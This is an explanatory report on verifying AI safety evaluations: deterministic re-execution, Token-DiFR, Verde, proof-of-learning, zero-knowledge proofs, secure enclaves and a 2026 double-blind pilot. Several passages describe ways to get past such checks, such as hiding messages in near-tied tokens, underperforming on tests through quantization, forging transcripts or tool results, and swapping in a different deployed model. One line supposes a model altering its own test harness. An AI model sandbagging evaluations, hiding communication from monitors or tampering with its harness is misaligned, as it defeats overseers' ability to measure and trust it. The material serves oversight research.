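Suppose a verifier re-runs task 40 of the invented evaluation and gets a different transcript. The developer blames rounding and may well be right. In the Feynman experiment, two answers picked at random would be identical less than 8% of the time, since no single answer made up more than 7.8% of the total. The verifier should therefore expect a mismatch even from an honest developer, so a mismatch is very weak evidence of fraud. But a developer who edited the transcript or ran a weaker model could also blame rounding.

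Cankaya, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls this "plausible deniability". The paper considers a "covert adversary", who complies with monitoring only when cheating would probably be detected. Its main example is rival states under an AI treaty. Such an adversary could also use the verifier's tolerance for noise to hide messages in the choice between nearly tied tokens, or to process unreported requests in the same batch as the declared ones.

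### Fixing the order of the additions

Thinking Machines Lab's remedy is batch-invariant computation, in which the software adds the numbers for each request in the same order regardless of batch size. For matrix multiplication, the lab divided the work the same way for all batch sizes, even where another way would have been faster. The result was about 20% slower than NVIDIA's standard library.

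Attention, the operation that relates each token to earlier ones, needed more care because the number of earlier tokens grows as the model generates text. Standard software might divide 1,000 earlier tokens into four pieces of 250, but use a different number of pieces when the load changes. The lab fixed the piece size at 256 tokens, so 1,000 tokens always divide into three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

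With these changes, all 1,000 answers to the Feynman prompt were identical. In a separate speed test, a smaller model took 42 seconds to answer 1,000 requests, about 62% longer than the 26 seconds it took on the standard software. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that SGLang, a widely used program for running models, reduced this slowdown to about 34%. According to Cankaya, the Chinese company DeepSeek claims minimal slowdown from the batch-invariant routines in its V4 models. These are the developers' own measurements, but even the largest slowdown would be acceptable for a safety evaluation, since a three-hour test would take about five hours.

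The most direct test of re-execution comes from Eigen Labs, a company that sells verifiable AI services. In *EigenAI*, Alves, Stephens and colleagues (2026) ran 1,000 prompts on two H100 machines with identical software. For each run, they hashed the prompt, logits and output tokens together. The hashes matched in all 10,000 runs. When they compared an A100 with an H100, none matched. The hash covers the logits, so it changes if even one final digit differs, and the A100 comparison therefore does not show how often the text itself changed. During testing, faulty memory also made the outputs vary until the team turned on error correction, so a verifier should rule out broken hardware before treating a mismatch as fraud.

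Even with batch invariance, the verifier still needs the same generation of chip and the same software as the developer. Cankaya points out another drawback, that the outputs no longer carry any trace of the batch size. A treaty inspector who suspects a data centre of doing unreported work might prefer ordinary software, because its rounding errors depend on how many requests ran together.

### Predicting the rounding errors

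Cankaya left the standard software unchanged and tried to predict its rounding errors exactly. Repeated runs under fixed conditions showed zero difference for nearly every model tested. The exceptions were some models whose developers had compressed the weights to integers. Cankaya traced the problem to a few routines that add numbers in whatever order the cores finish. One of the affected models became deterministic when it ran with a different routine.

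A developer who avoids such routines can make its computation reproducible by recording five things:

1. the model of chip
2. the exact weights, in the compressed or uncompressed form that ran
3. how the software divided the model among chips
4. the versions of all the software, including any custom code
5. the batch size at each step

The first four rarely change during a run, and the batch size adds one whole number per step.

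A verifier with this information can repeat the computation on the same kind of chip. Cankaya also wrote an emulator, a program that runs on ordinary processors and reproduces the GPU's rounding exactly. NVIDIA's matrix units line up the products in a sum and cut off any digits that fall outside a fixed window, so the emulator cuts off the same digits. The chips also approximate functions such as exponentials, so Cankaya recorded a chip's output for every possible 32-bit input to the exponential function in a 4-gigabyte table. The emulator also adds numbers in the same order as each software routine.

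Cankaya tested the emulator on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. It predicted about 71 million intermediate values without error for one attention block on an A100 with an input of 4,000 tokens. It also predicted the whole model's computation exactly for inputs of 32 and 250 tokens. It failed in one setting. On an H100 with an input of 100 tokens, NVIDIA's library switched to a proprietary routine that Cankaya had not modelled, and the emulator got 37.9% of the values from one operation wrong.

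These results are convincing evidence that most of the "noise" is predictable, but weaker evidence that a verifier could emulate a leading model today. The emulator covers only NVIDIA chips and "dense" models, which use all their weights for every token, while most leading models use only some of their weights for each token. Cankaya inspected the code of one such model and found no kind of arithmetic that the emulator lacks, but has not extended the emulator to run it. The whole-model tests were also short compared with evaluations, in which a single transcript may run to many thousands of tokens.

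Emulation is slow, so Cankaya proposes checking a random sample. If a fraction p of the records is false and the verifier checks k of them, the probability of finding at least one false record is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 0.1% and k = 3,200, P is about 96%. The total number of records does not matter as long as it is much larger than k. Cankaya's figures imply that about 30 server processors could check such a sample in a day, assuming 6,000 tokens per record and a model that uses 100 billion weights for each token. A sample ten times as large, with much longer records, would need thousands of processors.

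### Measuring the difference that remains

Sometimes the verifier cannot match or emulate the developer's machines. For these cases, *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) allows for some noise and tests whether a transcript contains more than it should. Its main method, Token-DiFR, also works at temperatures above 0 because the developer and the verifier share a seed, the number from which the software generates its random choices.

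A common way to draw a token is to add a random number g, multiplied by the temperature T, to each logit ℓ and take the token with the highest total. The same seed gives the same random numbers, so the developer and verifier can differ only in their logits. If the verifier's calculation selects token v and the transcript contains token c, the score for that position is

d = (ℓ_v + T·g_v) − (ℓ_c + T·g_c).

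Suppose the verifier's totals are 14.02 for "Queens", 14.01 for "New" and 9.50 for "Ohio". If the transcript has "Queens", d is 0. If it has "New", d is 0.01, and rounding could easily have changed the choice. If it has "Ohio", d is 4.52, which is very hard to explain by rounding. Token-DiFR caps extremely large scores and averages the rest over many tokens. The verifier sets the threshold for suspicion by running the method on outputs it knows to be honest.

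The verifier feeds the developer's finished transcript through the model instead of generating a new one, which would be slower. The model computes each token from the developer's earlier tokens, so a harmless difference at token 103 does not affect the comparison at token 104. In the experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly.

Karvonen and colleagues tested three open models with 2,000 prompts, using several correct set-ups and several deliberately incorrect ones. One incorrect set-up used 4-bit quantization, which stores each weight in 4 bits instead of the usual 16. This makes a model cheaper to run but can make it less capable, so a developer might use it to get a low score on a dangerous-capability test. Token-DiFR detected the quantization with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens.

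AUC stands for "area under the curve". The curve plots the share of faulty batches that the method catches against the share of honest batches that it wrongly flags, at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen faulty batch scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Karvonen and colleagues report a stricter version that considers only thresholds with a false-alarm rate of at most 1%. At a 1% rate, a regulator checking a thousand honest batches would still wrongly flag about ten, so an alarm should lead to a longer check before anyone makes an accusation.

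Smaller changes are harder to detect. Detecting that the model's working memory was stored at lower precision typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. For one of the three models, the averaged score could not reliably distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from the declared 1.0 when the honest set-ups included different kinds of GPU, but it could when the verifier used the same hardware and software as the provider.

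The shared seed also makes evasion harder. A simpler check measures only how probable the tokens are on average, and Karvonen and colleagues defeated it by adjusting a compressed model's temperature until the average looked right. Token-DiFR still detected the compressed model. Cankaya objects that any statistical method can only limit what a cheat hides within the permitted noise, whereas requiring an exact match prevents a cheat from hiding anything there.

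Karvonen and colleagues also describe Activation-DiFR, which compares compressed fingerprints of the model's internal values and can detect 4-bit quantization from two tokens. But they acknowledge that such fingerprints do not show that the model wrote the text. A developer could invent a transcript, run the right model over it and submit a perfect fingerprint. A hash of the model's final internal values, which Cankaya suggests storing as a compact record, has the same weakness. The verifier must also check that the logits and the seed select each token.

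### Re-executing the 100-task test

For the invented evaluation, the developer would log Cankaya's five items, the temperature, the other sampling settings and the seed. The verifier should supply the random number from which the seed is derived, because otherwise the developer could try many seeds and keep one with which the model does badly. With this information and the weights, a verifier can catch the two frauds that a log alone can't expose: running a weaker model and fabricating the transcripts.

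Spot checks work badly on such a small test. Suppose the developer forged the transcripts of two tasks that the model had solved, reducing its score from 20 to 18. A verifier who re-executes ten random tasks has only a 19% chance of picking at least one of the two, and re-executing fifty raises the chance to 75%. Re-executing all 100 tasks takes little compute, so the verifier should do them all. A verifier who uses Token-DiFR should score each transcript separately, because an average over the whole test could hide two forgeries among 98 honest transcripts.

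Re-executing the model alone does not detect falsified tool results. In many dangerous-capability tests, the model issues commands to a computer and reads the results, and the recorded results are part of the model's input in the re-run. If the developer inserted a false error message and the model gave up, the model will give up again in the re-run and every token will match. The verifier therefore has to run the commands again too, or get a record of the results from a machine the developer does not control.

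A verifier may also want to check whether the model a provider sells is the one that was tested. Karvonen and colleagues suggest sending the public service requests at temperature 0, which requires no shared seed, and comparing its answers with those of a trusted copy of the tested model. They warn that a dishonest provider could run the tested model only for temperature-0 requests.

All of these checks require a copy of the weights. Developers guard their weights closely and may refuse to hand them over. Zero-knowledge proofs would let developers keep the weights secret, but would require far more computation.

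### Refereed delegation

If the verifier's re-run contradicts the developer's record, a regulator or court can use refereed delegation to settle the dispute by recomputing a tiny part of the work. This helps when the regulator or court doesn't have the machines to run everything a third time.

Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, applied the idea to AI. Most of them work at the company Gensyn, and they had in mind a customer who pays two strangers to do the same computation. If two runs start from the same state and end in different ones, there must be a first step at which they part. Verde finds that step by comparing hashes. For a training run of 8,000 steps, it could work as follows:

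1. Each party saves the state of the model every 400 steps, which makes 20 checkpoints, and sends the referee their hashes. The referee finds the first pair that differs, say at step 2,400. The runs still agreed at step 2,000.
2. Both parties re-run steps 2,001 to 2,400 and send a hash every 20 steps. The referee narrows the dispute to 20 steps.
3. Both parties re-run those 20 steps and send a hash after each one. The referee now knows the single step at which they part.
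4. Both parties re-run that step and send a hash for each operation in it, such as one matrix multiplication. The referee finds the first operation on which they disagree.
5. If the parties agree on the inputs to that operation but not on its output, the referee recomputes it and sees who is wrong.

Each party repeats 421 of the 8,000 steps, or about 5%. The referee performs one operation, which takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. Each checkpoint's hash is the root of a Merkle tree over all the operations in the preceding step, so a party can't change its account of a step between the early rounds and the end. The procedure also works for a model that is answering prompts.

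For this to work, honest parties must get identical results, or the referee would have to judge differences caused only by rounding. Arun and colleagues therefore wrote RepOps, a library of operations that always add in the same order, even on different GPUs. For matrix multiplication, RepOps computes the entries of the result in parallel but adds up each entry's products one after another. With a model of about a billion weights on an A100, RepOps added 58% to the time for producing text and 67% to training time. On an older and smaller chip, it added 218% and 374%. Because two parties each do all the work, the total computation is at least twice that of a single run, and Arun and colleagues put the total at less than ten times.

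Verde guarantees the right answer only if at least one party is honest. If both cheat in the same way, no dispute reaches the referee. If they cheat in different ways, the referee exposes one and accepts the other's false result. The safety of the assumption depends on who the parties are. Two rival states under a treaty have little reason to collude, but a developer and an auditor it pays might have some.

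RepOps worked only on a single GPU with 32-bit numbers, while developers train large models on many GPUs and commonly use lower precision. Arun and colleagues expect the same principle to extend to many GPUs but left that for later work.

### Checking claims about training

A safety case may also depend on how the developer trained the model, for example on a claim that the training data contained nothing about making dangerous pathogens. Rerunning all of the training would usually be far too expensive. In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) proposed re-executing a sample of it, mainly to help a developer prove that it had trained a stolen model.

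During training, the developer saves the weights as a checkpoint every k steps. It also records which data it used at each step, a signature of that data, and settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each step changes the weights. The verifier loads a checkpoint, repeats the next k steps with the recorded data and compares the resulting weights with the next checkpoint. The two rarely match exactly, so the verifier accepts any difference below a chosen tolerance. To save work, the verifier checks only the intervals in which the weights changed most. Suppose training takes 10,000 steps in ten passes through the data, with a checkpoint every 100 steps. If the verifier checks two intervals per pass, it repeats 2,000 steps, a fifth of the total.

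The verifier must also check the starting weights, because a thief could take a finished model, train it for a few more steps and claim that the stolen weights were randomly generated. The verifier either tests whether the starting weights are consistent with the declared method of random initialization or, if they came from an earlier model, requires a proof of learning for that model.

Jia and colleagues argued that faking a proof of learning would take at least as much computation as honest training. Later papers produced false proofs that passed the check with less computation than honest training requires. One of them, *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022), which several of the original researchers co-wrote, concludes that nobody can design a provably robust version without a better understanding of deep learning. Arun and colleagues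 consider such methods suitable, at best, for low-value tasks. A regulator should therefore not accept a proof of learning as the main evidence for a claim about training.

Current proposals try to remove the need for a tolerance or to constrain the developer earlier. Verde removes the need for a tolerance by making honest training runs identical. In another method, proposed by Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) and described by Arun and colleagues, the developer computes at higher precision than it needs, rounds the results, and records which way it rounded whenever a result could have been rounded either way. A verifier on a different chip then rounds the same way in those cases. For a model with 1.5 billion weights, the records took up 18 megabytes per training step, or 180 gigabytes over 10,000 steps, and training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long. Arun and colleagues object that the method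 fails if a rounding error grows large enough to affect the digits kept after rounding. Fang and colleagues recommend better models of the noise and consider commitments promising, particularly a commitment to the training data.

Exact repetition is harder for training than for answering prompts, because some standard training routines still add numbers in an unpredictable order. Cankaya notes that deterministic alternatives exist and that DeepSeek already prefers them. LMSYS reports perfectly reproducible training of a model with 8 billion weights by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Developers also have their own reasons to want exact repetition. In an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, a model's performance collapsed partway through training when there were small numerical differences between the software that generated text and the software that trained on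 it. Training went smoothly when the two agreed exactly.

Even when re-execution is exact, a verifier who checks only a sample of the training can easily miss a brief departure from what the developer declared. If the developer used undeclared data in one of 100 intervals, and the verifier re-executed 20 intervals chosen at random, the verifier would have a 20% chance of finding the undeclared data.

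## Prototypes and pilots: proving a score without handing over the model

Developers almost never give outsiders the weights that re-execution requires, because the weights are expensive to produce and a thief could use them to run the model without its safeguards. The evaluator often needs to keep the test secret too. An evaluator who tests a model through the developer's API, the online service that customers' software uses, has to send the developer every question in readable form. The developer could then train the model on the questions, deliberately or by accident. If the test consists of harmful requests, the developer could train the model to refuse those requests while it still answers other harmful ones. Questions about biological weapons may also be classified or too dangerous to share.

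*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that evaluations have to protect both parties' secrets and that current methods protect the evaluator's especially poorly. An evaluator can ask for a contract and a promise that the developer will not store the questions, but has to trust the developer to keep them. An evaluator with the model's weights could keep the questions secret by running the test itself, but Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) write in *Double Blind Evals* that they know of no outside evaluator who has received a leading model's unencrypted weights for this purpose.

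Zero-knowledge proofs let the developer keep the weights on its own machines and prove what they computed. Secure enclaves let the developer and the evaluator combine their secrets inside a sealed part of a computer. Enclaves require more trust in hardware but far less computation.

### What a zero-knowledge proof of a score contains

A zero-knowledge proof shows that somebody did a computation correctly and reveals nothing else about its secret inputs. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, applied such proofs to model evaluations. The developer commits to the weights W by publishing their hash, H(W). For each question x and answer y, the developer then proves this statement:

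*I know weights W whose hash is H(W), and the model with those weights gives the answer y to the question x.*

The question, the answer and the hash are public. The weights stay secret, although the proof does reveal the general type of model.

To make the proof, software breaks the model's computation down into a very long list of simple equations, called constraints. Suppose one step is 2 × 3 + 4 × 5. The software writes down the running totals 0, 6 and 26, and each total has to satisfy

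m_i = m_(i−1) + a_i · b_i,

where m_i is the running total and a_i and b_i are the i-th pair of numbers to multiply. The proof shows that the totals satisfy every constraint, without revealing the numbers. For functions that don't reduce to sums and products, the software proves that each input and output appear together in a table.

The software uses fixed-point numbers, which add up to the same total in any order, so it avoids the rounding differences that complicate re-execution. However, the proof covers a slightly rounded copy of the model, whose answers may sometimes differ from the original's.

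The developer can run the whole test at normal speed and make the proofs afterwards. A language model needs a separate proof for each token. Anyone can then check that all the proofs contain the same H(W) and count the correct answers. A developer who invented the transcripts could not produce valid proofs for them.

Publishing a proof for every answer also publishes the answers, and a rival could use them to train a copy of the model. To prevent this, the developer can make a further proof that reveals only the total score, such as 18 out of 100. But then outside reviewers cannot read the transcripts to catch scoring errors.

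The method relies on a trusted setup, but not on trusted hardware. The setup uses secret random numbers, and anyone who kept them could undermine the proofs. Many people therefore contribute random numbers in turn, and the setup is secure if at least one of them destroys their contribution.

A larger limitation is that the method protects the developer's model but not the test questions, which the developer has to see to run the model on them. South and colleagues describe how to keep a test private by publishing only its hash, but this hides the test only from the public.

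### Proving costs

South and colleagues measured how long it takes to make and check one proof for several small models:

| Model | Weights | Time to make one proof | Time to check it | Size of the key needed to make it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 30 | 0.1 seconds | 0.01 seconds | 715 kilobytes |
| Small image classifier | 19,800 | 3.1 seconds | 0.03 seconds | 390 megabytes |
| LSTM (an older type of language model) | 29,000 | 35 seconds | 0.10 seconds | 4.1 gigabytes |
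| Image generator | 1,065,000 | 142 seconds | 0.42 seconds | 16 gigabytes |
| nanoGPT (a small version of a modern language model) | 250,000 | 2,781 seconds | 2.69 seconds | 219 gigabytes |

Checking a proof is quick, so almost all the work falls to the developer. Proving time depends more on the number of operations than on the number of weights. nanoGPT has a quarter of the image generator's weights but performs four times as many operations, and its proof took twenty times as long. South and colleagues say that proving time grows roughly in proportion to the number of constraints, but it grew much faster than that between these two models.

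At 46 minutes per token, proving an evaluation of 100 tasks with 1,000 tokens each would take one machine almost nine years. The developer could divide the work among many machines, because the proofs for different tokens do not depend on one another. But Qwen3-235B, the open model in the Feynman experiment, has almost a million times as many weights as nanoGPT.

The method has improved since, though it is hard to tell by how much. South and colleagues note that other researchers have proved the output of particular large language models with software written specially for GPUs. Proofs have historically been many orders of magnitude slower than running the model itself. At a May 2026 meeting hosted by the research group FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, Bing-Jyue Chen of the University of Illinois described how several groups have narrowed this gap over two years. *AViD Workshop 2026*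 (2026), a report on the meeting, calls real-time proofs for leading models "an increasingly plausible prospect in coming years" but gives no timings.

Others are more cautious. In April, Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, still considered the proofs too computationally demanding for models with tens of billions of weights. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, a September survey of ways to govern AI models in use, places them in a category it defines as roughly five to ten years from deployment. The proofs may be usable for safety evaluations sooner than for chatbots, because a regulator can accept a proof that arrives weeks after the run. But regulators should not yet write rules that depend on such proofs for the largest models.

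### How a secure enclave works

A secure enclave is a hardware-isolated part of a computer whose memory the machine's owner is not meant to read or alter. Its usual purpose is to protect a customer from a cloud company that might read the customer's data or secretly run a different program. Trask and colleagues explain how it does this. The process has six steps:

1. **Identity.** The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives a private signing key from them, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key.
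2. **Encryption.** When the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory. It destroys the key when the enclave stops.
3. **Measurement.** Each layer of software hashes the next layer before starting it. The hashes cover the firmware, the operating system and the evaluation program.
4. **Attestation.** The chip signs a report that contains these hashes, a random number from the verifier and a new public key that belongs to this enclave. The random number shows that the report is fresh.
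5. **Comparison.** Each party checks the signature, the certificate and the random number, and compares the hashes with the ones it expects.
6. **Release.** If everything matches, each party encrypts its data with the enclave's public key and sends it in.

A hash on its own shows only that the enclave is running some fixed program. To learn which program, the parties need reproducible builds, meaning that anyone who compiles the public source code gets the same file, bit for bit. An evaluator can then compile the code, hash the result and compare the hash with the one in the report. It can also ask someone else to do this, and a single honest person who gets a different hash is enough to expose a substitution. The lowest layers, including the chip's firmware, are closed-source, so everyone has to trust the manufacturer for these.

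The parties also have to read the source code, because an enclave will run even a program that copies out all their data. For example, they need to check that the operating system inside doesn't allow remote logins. Otherwise, an administrator could log in and change the program after the chip had signed the report.

### Attestable Audits

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes an enclave system built at the University of Cambridge for AI evaluations. The paper assumes that the developer will not share the weights, that the auditor will share the test only with a regulator, and that the evaluation runs on a third party's computers.

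The auditor and regulator first agree on the test questions and the code that runs and scores them. If the model is too large for the enclave, the developer can load it into a separate enclave that compresses it, and that enclave signs a statement linking the hash of the original to the hash of the compressed version. The audit then runs as follows:

1. A fresh enclave starts, creates a key pair and attests to its software and its public key.
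2. The developer checks the attestation and sends the encrypted model. The auditor does the same with the test.
3. The enclave decrypts both and hashes them.
4. It runs the test in a sandbox, a restricted area from which neither the model nor the test code can interfere with the rest of the enclave.
5. It releases one overall result, together with a signed statement that links the result to the hashes of the model and the test.
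6. It publishes the statement in a tamper-evident log and shuts down.

In the published pseudocode, the data the enclave signs at the end includes the hashes of the model and test but not the result, so a dishonest operator could attach a different score to a genuine signature. Anyone who implements the system should correct this.

Schnabl and colleagues tested the system with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion weights, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. The enclaves had only CPUs and limited memory, so the team used a 4-bit version of the model. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), XSum (summaries of news articles) and ToxicChat (requests that may draw out toxic replies). For comparison, they ran the same 4-bit model without an enclave, once with the same number of processor cores and once on a machine of the same price. They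 also ran a 16-bit version on a GPU.

| | Enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, same price | GPU, 16-bit model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |
| Summary quality (1 is best) | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |

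Schnabl and colleagues report in their summary that the enclave cost 2.2 times as much as an ordinary processor and 21.7 times as much as a GPU. The first figure compares the enclave with the same processor cores outside an enclave, but the second compares an ordinary processor, with no enclave, to the GPU. By the paper's measurements, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU and was 110 times slower. Most of that difference comes from running a language model without a GPU. They estimate that an enclave with a suitable GPU could reduce the overhead to about five times.

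The enclave probably had no effect on accuracy. With 500 questions, chance alone easily explains the differences between the three runs of the compressed model. The GPU model scored 7.5 points higher than the enclave model on MMLU, which Schnabl and colleagues attribute to its higher precision and different input length limit. The true gap may be smaller, since the text also gives 54.6% for the GPU model without explaining how that figure relates to 58.9%. Some of the enclave model's losses came from replies that the scoring code could not read as an answer, and its accuracy without them was 57.4%.

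In a dangerous-capability test, even a small loss of accuracy from compression could make a model look safe. Suppose the compressed model solves 18 of the 100 tasks in the invented evaluation, while the full model would have solved 21. The enclave would correctly attest to a score below the threshold of 20, but the developer would release the full model, which scores above it. The signed link between the two versions proves only that one came from the other, though Schnabl and colleagues suggest it can convince others that the compressed model is a valid approximation. To show that the two have similar abilities, the developer would have to test both, at least on tasks that are not secret.

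### The double-blind pilot

In August 2026, Google and several partners announced a test that kept both a commercial model and an unpublished benchmark secret. Google DeepMind (2026) called it the world's first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary model of this class. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the fastest and cheapest of the Gemini 2.5 family and by then far from Google's most capable.

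The evaluator was the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit launched in January 2026 by Miles Brundage, lead author on *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*. The prompts came from AILuminate, a safety benchmark that the industry consortium MLCommons maintains. MLCommons keeps some prompts in reserve, and the pilot used prompts that no model had processed. They covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive hazards, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime.

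An enclave normally protects a customer from a cloud company, but here it had to protect two users of the same machine from each other. If both could read the entire program, each could check that it released only the agreed result before sending in any data. But a developer's code for running a model contains trade secrets, and an evaluator's scoring code may too.

Trask and colleagues' solution lets each party black out parts of its code. Software checks that the hidden parts call only functions on an approved list, such as the basic operations of open-source AI libraries, none of which can send data out of the enclave. The evaluator can then accept code it cannot read, because that code cannot pass on the questions. This protects the test's secrecy but not its accuracy. Hidden code could still be written to weaken the model, because adding noise to the model's calculations requires only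 ordinary arithmetic.

PySyft, a program by the non-profit OpenMined, coordinated the evaluation. In its procedure, one party rents the enclave and starts it. Both parties check the attestation, upload their code and data, and review each other's code. The enclave runs the evaluation only when both have approved it, and it sends the result to whichever party they chose in advance. The party that rents the enclave has only one special power: it can switch the enclave off.

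In the pilot, the enclave ran on Google's cloud and combined an Intel processor with one NVIDIA H100 GPU. AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the model's answers and had its own staff grade them. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* reports that AVERI then gave Google a confidential assessment, which was mainly qualitative with some small-scale figures. Brundage has said that AVERI took no payment for the work. AVERI refuses cash from the leading AI companies but accepts credits for using their models, including Google DeepMind's.

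Singapore's AI Safety Institute separately evaluated the same model, using its own private prompts meant to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore in particular. This second evaluation is useful evidence that the set-up does not depend on one benchmark.

The pilot's computing overhead was less than 5%, if NVIDIA's measurements apply to it. Trask and colleagues cite those measurements but report none of their own. They say that legal agreements and code review took far more effort than the computing.

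### Gaps in the pilot

Trask and colleagues list several ways the pilot fell short of their design. Gemini's software includes proprietary components, and replacing them with open-source ones would have taken too much engineering. AVERI therefore accepted that it could not inspect all the code and that the approved list did not cover all of it.

The enclave's operating system is open-source, and Google publishes the expected hashes. But each build uses private signing keys, so an outsider cannot compile the source and get the same file. Outsiders have validated Google's build process, which is weaker evidence than an exact match.

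Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation report. Enclaves are normally designed so that a cloud company could cheat only with the chip manufacturer's help. In the pilot, Google was both the cloud company and the developer under evaluation, and it helped verify the enclave, so AVERI had to trust it considerably more than the general design requires. An evaluator could reduce this dependence by renting the enclave from one of the developer's competitors and independently checking the chip manufacturer's signature, although the developer might be reluctant to send its weights to a competitor.

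Nobody published a safety score or the number of prompts. Outsiders learned that the method can run on a commercial model, but not how safe the model is. For a safety case, the parties would at least have to give the regulator the result and its attestation.

The 2026 pilot still went well beyond a small test that OpenMined ran in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes the earlier test as the first practical use of H100 enclaves for an evaluation across two organisations. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, a public model from 2019, in place of one of its own models, and the institute supplied five rows from the biology dataset CAMEL-bio in place of a confidential test. The computation took just over a minute. Because the model was already public, the test could show that the software worked but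 not that a company would trust it with valuable weights. The 2026 pilot showed that one company would, at least for a small model on its own cloud.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has signed a research agreement with OpenMined on evaluations that keep models, data or benchmarks confidential, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*.

A harder test would be a leading model whose weights take up several terabytes. A single H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so such a model needs many GPUs with encrypted connections between them. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes current enclaves as typically unsuitable for the most powerful models, and Trask and colleagues name clusters of GPUs as their next step. Until then, developers of the largest models will be tempted to test a smaller version, as in *Attestable Audits*.

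### Matching the tested model to the deployed one

A genuine score for one model is not evidence about another. South and colleagues imagine a company that trains a version of its model to be safe, reports that version's results, then sells a version without the safety training because it performs better. They compare this to Volkswagen, whose cars ran more cleanly during emissions tests than on the road.

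Customers can use the hash of the weights to catch this. Under South and colleagues' scheme, a customer who doubts an answer can challenge the company to prove that the weights with the tested hash produce that answer. The company does not know in advance which answers customers will challenge. Since a proof costs much more than an answer, the customer might pay for the proof and receive a reward if the company fails to provide it.

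If each proof costs c and a fraction q of the answers come from the wrong model, a customer who challenges answers at random breaks even when the reward for catching one of these answers is c/q. For example, if a proof costs $10 and 1% of the answers come from the wrong model, the reward has to be $1,000. South and colleagues divide by the probability of a challenge instead of q. That can't be right, because challenging more often raises the customer's costs and expected rewards in the same proportion.

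A successful challenge shows that the tested weights can produce the answer, but a different model might have produced it too. This is quite likely for a one-word answer and very unlikely for a long one, so customers should challenge long answers.

*Attestable Audits* includes a more direct method. After the audit, the developer serves customers from an enclave that hashes the model when loading it and stops if the hash differs from the one in the log. Each answer comes with a signed statement linking it to the model, the prompt and the audit result. The developer must run its whole service in enclaves but needs no zero-knowledge proofs.

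*AViD Workshop 2026* describes proof of which model version is running as feasible with current methods and commercially useful. Developers would also benefit, because it would show whether an employee or intruder had tampered with a model. Anthropic has publicly committed to building a prototype that signs a model's outputs in a way that ties them to its weights.

Compressing or retraining a model after the audit changes its hash, so the developer would have to audit the model again or attest to what it changed. A hash of the weights also doesn't cover the rest of the system. A company might test a model with filters that block dangerous answers and then turn the filters off, or give the deployed model tools that the tested one lacked. Bicakci proposes a broader attestation for AI models that help assess grant applications, covering the scoring rubric, the prompt template and the input as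 well as the model. A safety case could likewise list everything that has to stay the same.

In their account of the 2026 pilot, Trask and colleagues do not describe comparing the weights in the enclave with those behind Google's public service. An evaluator could compare them using the method that Karvonen and colleagues suggest for public services, with harmless questions to keep the test secret.

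### What an attested score leaves open

Everyone who relies on an attestation trusts the chip manufacturer. If the manufacturer misuses its certification keys or they leak, someone could sign a report for an enclave that does not exist. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on chips from several manufacturers, so that each reader can rely on the manufacturer they trust most. This makes the score more credible but also makes a leak more likely, because the failure of any one enclave would expose both the model and the test.

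Enclaves also give limited protection against skilled attackers who have physical access to the machine. This weakness matters most when the party under inspection owns the data centre. *AViD Workshop 2026* concludes that attestations from inside a data centre controlled by a hostile state are probably insufficient on their own, and recommends adding outside measurements, such as power use.

According to Bicakci, an attestation report shows that the system started with the approved software. Another limit is that the report may not show later changes, because a hash that the chip took at startup does not change when the software does. Trask and colleagues speculate that if a model tried to change its own harness during a test, the hash would stop matching and the enclave would halt at once. The enclave would do so only if it kept measuring itself, or if its software prevented such changes.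 This matters for tests of hacking ability, in which the model may well attack its surroundings.

An enclave does not prevent selective reporting either, so the parties still need to register each run before it starts. A developer that can switch off the enclave and see the score as it builds up might also stop a run that is going badly. The evaluator should therefore rent the enclave or at least receive the results first.

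Bicakci acknowledges that an attested test can still be a bad one. South and colleagues add that a developer could train a model specifically to do well on a known benchmark, then pass every check while serving the same model it tested. A secret test makes this much harder, but it also prevents other experts from criticising the questions. In *Attestable Audits*, the regulator reviews the test on everyone else's behalf, so the value of the score depends on the quality of that review.

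### Whether cloud companies sign evaluation results

Developers and customers already run many evaluations on commercial platforms, so having the platform sign the results would be a convenient first step. Ansari reviewed the main providers' documentation as it stood in May 2026. Amazon, OpenAI and Google all offered tools that run an evaluation and report the results, but none cryptographically signed those results. OpenAI plans to close its evaluation platform on 30 November 2026.

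In a related feature, Anthropic and Google sign parts of a model's intermediate reasoning so that their systems can recognise it when a customer's software sends it back. These signatures let the provider check its own records, but they do not prove to an outsider where an answer came from.

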